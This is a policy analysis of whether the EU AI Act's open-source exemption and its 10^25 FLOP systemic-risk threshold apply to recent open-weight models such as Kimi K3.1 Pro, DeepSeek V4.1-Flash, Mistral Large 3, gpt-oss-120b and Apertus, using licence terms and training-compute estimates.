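Moonshot AI began selling access to K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026. It published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). For those twelve days, people could use the model only through Moonshot's services, so it could not have qualified for the exemption under any licence.

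Moonshot's licences have become stricter. The Kimi K2 licence, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, added one condition to the MIT licence, which was that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The Commission might accept that as attribution. The licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it wants to resell the model as a cloud service. The newsletter Interconnected calls the limit "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

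K3.1 Pro has its own licence. If that licence keeps the resale clause, it fails the Commission's licence test, because the guidelines give a duty to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses as an example of a disqualifying term. If Moonshot charges for the separate agreement, the model probably fails the monetisation test too. The clause makes commercial sense because Moonshot earns money from hosting, and a cloud company could otherwise offer the same model for less.

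Disclosure is less of a problem. Moonshot released K3 with a technical report and some of the code it uses to run the model (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). These probably meet the Act's requirement for information on architecture and use.

K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts, so only the active part of its 2.8 trillion parameters counts toward training compute. In DeepSeek's recent models, about 3% of parameters are active. At that rate, K3.1 Pro would have 84 billion active parameters and would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 20 trillion training tokens. With 32 trillion tokens, roughly what DeepSeek used for an earlier model, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a guess based on comparable models, not on Moonshot's own figures. If K3.1 Pro used only 1.5% of its parameters, training on the same data would take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

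The estimate also leaves out post-training, which teaches a model to carry out tasks after it has learned to predict text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". The compute for K3 counts towards K3.1 Pro's total, so K3.1 Pro is probably above the threshold.

K3.1 Pro's capabilities also suggest systemic risk, whatever its training compute. Moonshot reports that it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot could reply that the model is about three months behind on the broader index that Raschka uses, but that is a small gap to base a rebuttal on.

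Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%. Moonshot's other changes to training raised the score far more than removing the material lowered it, perhaps because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

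Filtering is probably harder to undo than refusal training, because someone who fine-tunes the model has to supply the missing knowledge. But plenty of material on cyberattacks is public. The filter would count towards Moonshot's duty to reduce systemic risk, but it would not take the model out of the category.

If K3.1 Pro is above the threshold, Moonshot must notify the Commission, prepare both sets of documentation, appoint an EU representative and meet the duties in Article 55, on top of the copyright policy and training summary. If it is below, Moonshot would still have to prepare the documentation and appoint a representative because of the resale clause, but it would not have to notify the Commission or comply with Article 55.

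### DeepSeek V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash on 10 September and an update on 17 October, which appears to be its latest open model. Both versions use the MIT licence. The company's 51-page technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, explains the architecture in detail.

DeepSeek earns money by running V4.1-Flash for customers, at off-peak prices of $0.15 per million new input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). The service is optional, so it does not count as monetisation. The model passes all the openness tests.

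The model has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens, according to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*, a Chinese news report. During pre-training the network practises predicting each token, so 16 billion is the better figure:

6 × (16 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

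That is less than half the threshold. DeepSeek also expanded its reinforcement learning. Generating answers and training on them takes about eight operations per active parameter for each token. At that rate, DeepSeek would have needed about 44 trillion tokens of answers to reach 10^25, almost as many as it used in pre-training. V4.1-Flash is therefore very probably below the threshold, unless DeepSeek used a much larger model to write a lot of private training text.

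By contrast, the older V4-Pro is probably just above the threshold. It also has an MIT licence, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists 49 billion active parameters. DeepSeek pre-trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, which took at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its post-training included both reinforcement learning and distillation, and another 1.5 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would take the total past 10^25.

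DeepSeek says that tests by several parties show V4.1-Flash outperforming V4-Pro, and it has been sending customers' V4-Pro requests to the newer model since 14 September. The Chinese report notes one exception, V4-Pro's greater factual knowledge. So DeepSeek has replaced a model that probably triggers full systemic-risk duties with a mostly better one that probably triggers none.

For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek has to adopt a copyright policy, publish a training summary and cooperate with the authorities. It may not have published the summary, since AIAL could not find a DeepSeek summary in August.

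### Mistral Large 3

Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, without extra conditions. The company sells hosted access and helps businesses run its models, but nobody has to buy these services to get the weights. Mistral explains what the model can do and how to run it, which is enough to satisfy the Act even though the company keeps its training data secret.

Mistral says that the model has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and that the company trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. With that many active parameters, pre-training would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold at about 41 trillion tokens, while a run on 20 trillion tokens would take 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would reach the threshold after about 98 days.

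Mistral does not appear to have published the number of tokens or the length of the run. Few developers are known to have used more than 40 trillion tokens by late 2025, so Large 3 is probably below the threshold, somewhere between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, though a long post-training stage could push it over.

If the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, Mistral has the same three duties as DeepSeek. Its open-source status exempts it only from the two sets of documentation, since a company based in Paris doesn't need an EU representative anyway. If the model is above the threshold, Mistral loses the exemption and must also meet Article 55, which it has agreed to do by following the Code of Practice.

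### gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI's latest general-purpose open-weight models appear to be gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, both from August 2025. They are OpenAI's only entry in the timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). OpenAI gives these models away and earns its money from closed ones.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the Apache 2.0 license and a separate usage policy. An extra policy can disqualify a model, as Meta's does, but OpenAI's is very short and mainly requires users to comply with the law. They have to do that anyway, so the Commission would probably not treat the policy as a restriction. The model card and the published code for running the models should satisfy the disclosure test.

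The model card also says the main training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at full speed, which no real training run achieves, it would be 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The remaining doubt is about training text written by other models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions techniques informed by o3 and other advanced internal systems. If o3 wrote private training text, the compute used to write it would count, but the compute used to train o3 would not.

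OpenAI therefore has only the copyright, summary and cooperation duties for gpt-oss. The exemption helps the company little, because it has to document its closed models anyway.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI nevertheless fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI concluded that the model still did not reach the "High" level in its own risk framework. The Act requires this kind of testing only above the threshold, so a less careful company could have released the same model without it, whether the licence was open or not.

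### Apertus

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded model, in September 2025. It has an Apache 2.0 licence, and its developers published the training data and code as well as the weights. In the usage policy, they advise users to apply a filter that removes personal data from the output after deletion requests. They do not require the filter, so this advice should not affect the licence test.

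The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, all active, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than for V4.1-Flash, although the developers compared Apertus mainly with models such as Llama 3.1, from 2024. Apertus, the weaker model, is nearer the threshold because it is older and less efficient.

Apertus qualifies for the exemption. Its developers are in Switzerland, outside the EU, so without the exemption they would have to appoint an EU representative. But they published a training summary and a Code of Practice document alongside the model, so the exemption has saved them little work.

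### What changes with the label, and what with the threshold

The table adds V4-Pro because none of the five releases is both open and above the threshold. The table's compute figures are the pre-training estimates, except for gpt-oss-120b's, which is based on chip hours.

| | Probably below 10^25 FLOP | Probably above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the openness tests** | gpt-oss-120b (3 × 10^24), V4.1-Flash (4.3 × 10^24), Apertus (6.3 × 10^24), Mistral Large 3 (5 × 10^24 to 10^25): copyright policy, training summary, cooperation | DeepSeek V4-Pro (at least 9.4 × 10^24): all general duties and Article 55 |
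| **Fails the openness tests** | None of the five, unless K3.1 Pro used less compute than estimated: all general duties, but not Article 55 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (about 1.6 × 10^25): all general duties and Article 55 |

Above the threshold, both rows list the same duties. If Moonshot switched K3.1 Pro to the MIT licence, it would still have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, so it would gain no legal advantage by falsely calling the model open source.

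Below the threshold, the label affects only documentation and representation. Suppose DeepSeek added a resale clause like Moonshot's to V4.1-Flash and kept claiming the exemption. If the AI Office objected, DeepSeek would have to write the two sets of documentation and appoint an EU representative. It would not have to test whether the model can break into computer networks, and the documentation would record only the tests it had chosen to run.

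DeepSeek's two models show how much more the threshold matters. Both have the same licence and earn money in the same way. The newer one performs better on most benchmarks but took less than half the pre-training compute, so it probably escapes the duties in Article 55 without any false claim of openness. The European Commission describes training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

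The label has more effect under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the weights and the code for running them count as software, Moonshot would probably be a manufacturer, because it supplies K3.1 Pro commercially under a licence that is not open. Under an MIT licence it would more likely be a steward, even though the model's hacking score would be the same.

### Can the exemption hide a model above the threshold?

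The case against this view is that the AI Office has to find out which models are above the threshold, and the exemption removes evidence it could use. For example, public figures put V4-Pro's pre-training about 6 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold, so whether the model exceeds it depends on how much post-training DeepSeek did. The technical documentation would have to include the total training compute, but if DeepSeek believes in good faith that V4-Pro is below the threshold, it can rely on the exemption and not keep that documentation.

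Mistral Large 3 has the same problem, which a single missing figure would resolve. The problem does not arise for gpt-oss-120b or Apertus, because their developers published enough for a reasonable estimate.

A false open-source label could do the most harm with K3.1 Pro. If the resale clause disqualifies the model from the exemption, Moonshot must keep a file recording its training compute and have a representative in the EU, even if the company thinks the model is below the threshold. Moonshot could avoid doing both by wrongly claiming the exemption. A false label can therefore help a company above the threshold in practice, although it gives no legal relief.

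It's unclear how much this helps, because even a closed provider keeps its documentation until an authority asks for it. In both cases, someone has to suspect the model first. The AI Office can also require an exempt provider to disclose its training compute.

The AI Office can more easily form a suspicion about K3.1 Pro because the model's weights are open. It can examine and test the model directly, so it needs only a rough idea of the number of training tokens to estimate the compute.

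The missing paperwork still causes delay. A provider with no duty to keep the file may have to reconstruct the total from old records, and a provider without a representative has nobody in the EU to receive the request. Delay matters more for an open model because more people download the weights while the AI Office waits.

The missing documentation matters for models near the threshold, such as V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3, but it doesn't explain why V4.1-Flash falls outside the systemic-risk duties. Complete and honest documentation would probably put that model below 10^25 FLOP and confirm that DeepSeek has no such duties, unless the Commission acted on the model's capabilities. On balance, the threshold is therefore the larger gap, and open-washing makes it somewhat harder to enforce.

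### Which definitions would change the results

For each release, changing one definition would be enough to alter the outcome:

| Release | Change | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raise the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP | No presumption of systemic risk; Article 55 applies only if its capabilities justify it; documentation remains because of the licence |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Presume systemic risk from test scores instead of compute | Probably enters the category if V4-Pro does; exemption ends and Article 55 applies |
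| Mistral Large 3 | Require a detailed account of the training data | Exemption ends; Mistral has to write the documentation |
| gpt-oss-120b | Count the training compute of any larger model whose output it learned from | May pass 10^25 FLOP, depending on how OpenAI used o3 |
| Apertus | Treat unmonetised open release as non-commercial, as the Cyber Resilience Act does | Probably no duties for general-purpose models at all |

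The training-data requirement would also end the exemption for V4.1-Flash and gpt-oss-120b, so only Apertus would keep it. Critics of open-washing would welcome that, but the requirement would not oblige any of the three companies to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

Lowering the compute threshold would cover more models without separating the dangerous ones from the rest. A threshold of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would cover V4.1-Flash and Apertus but still not gpt-oss-120b. The two universities behind Apertus would then have to meet duties that legislators designed for the most advanced models. A threshold based on capabilities could include V4.1-Flash and leave Apertus out.

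A simpler solution to the detection problem would be to make the Article 53(2) exemption conditional on publishing total training compute, calculated by the Commission's method. DeepSeek would then have to state a figure for V4-Pro that included post-training, and Mistral would have to do the same for Large 3. Neither company would have to reveal its training data. A developer could still lie, but outsiders could check the figure against the model's size and report it if it looked too low.
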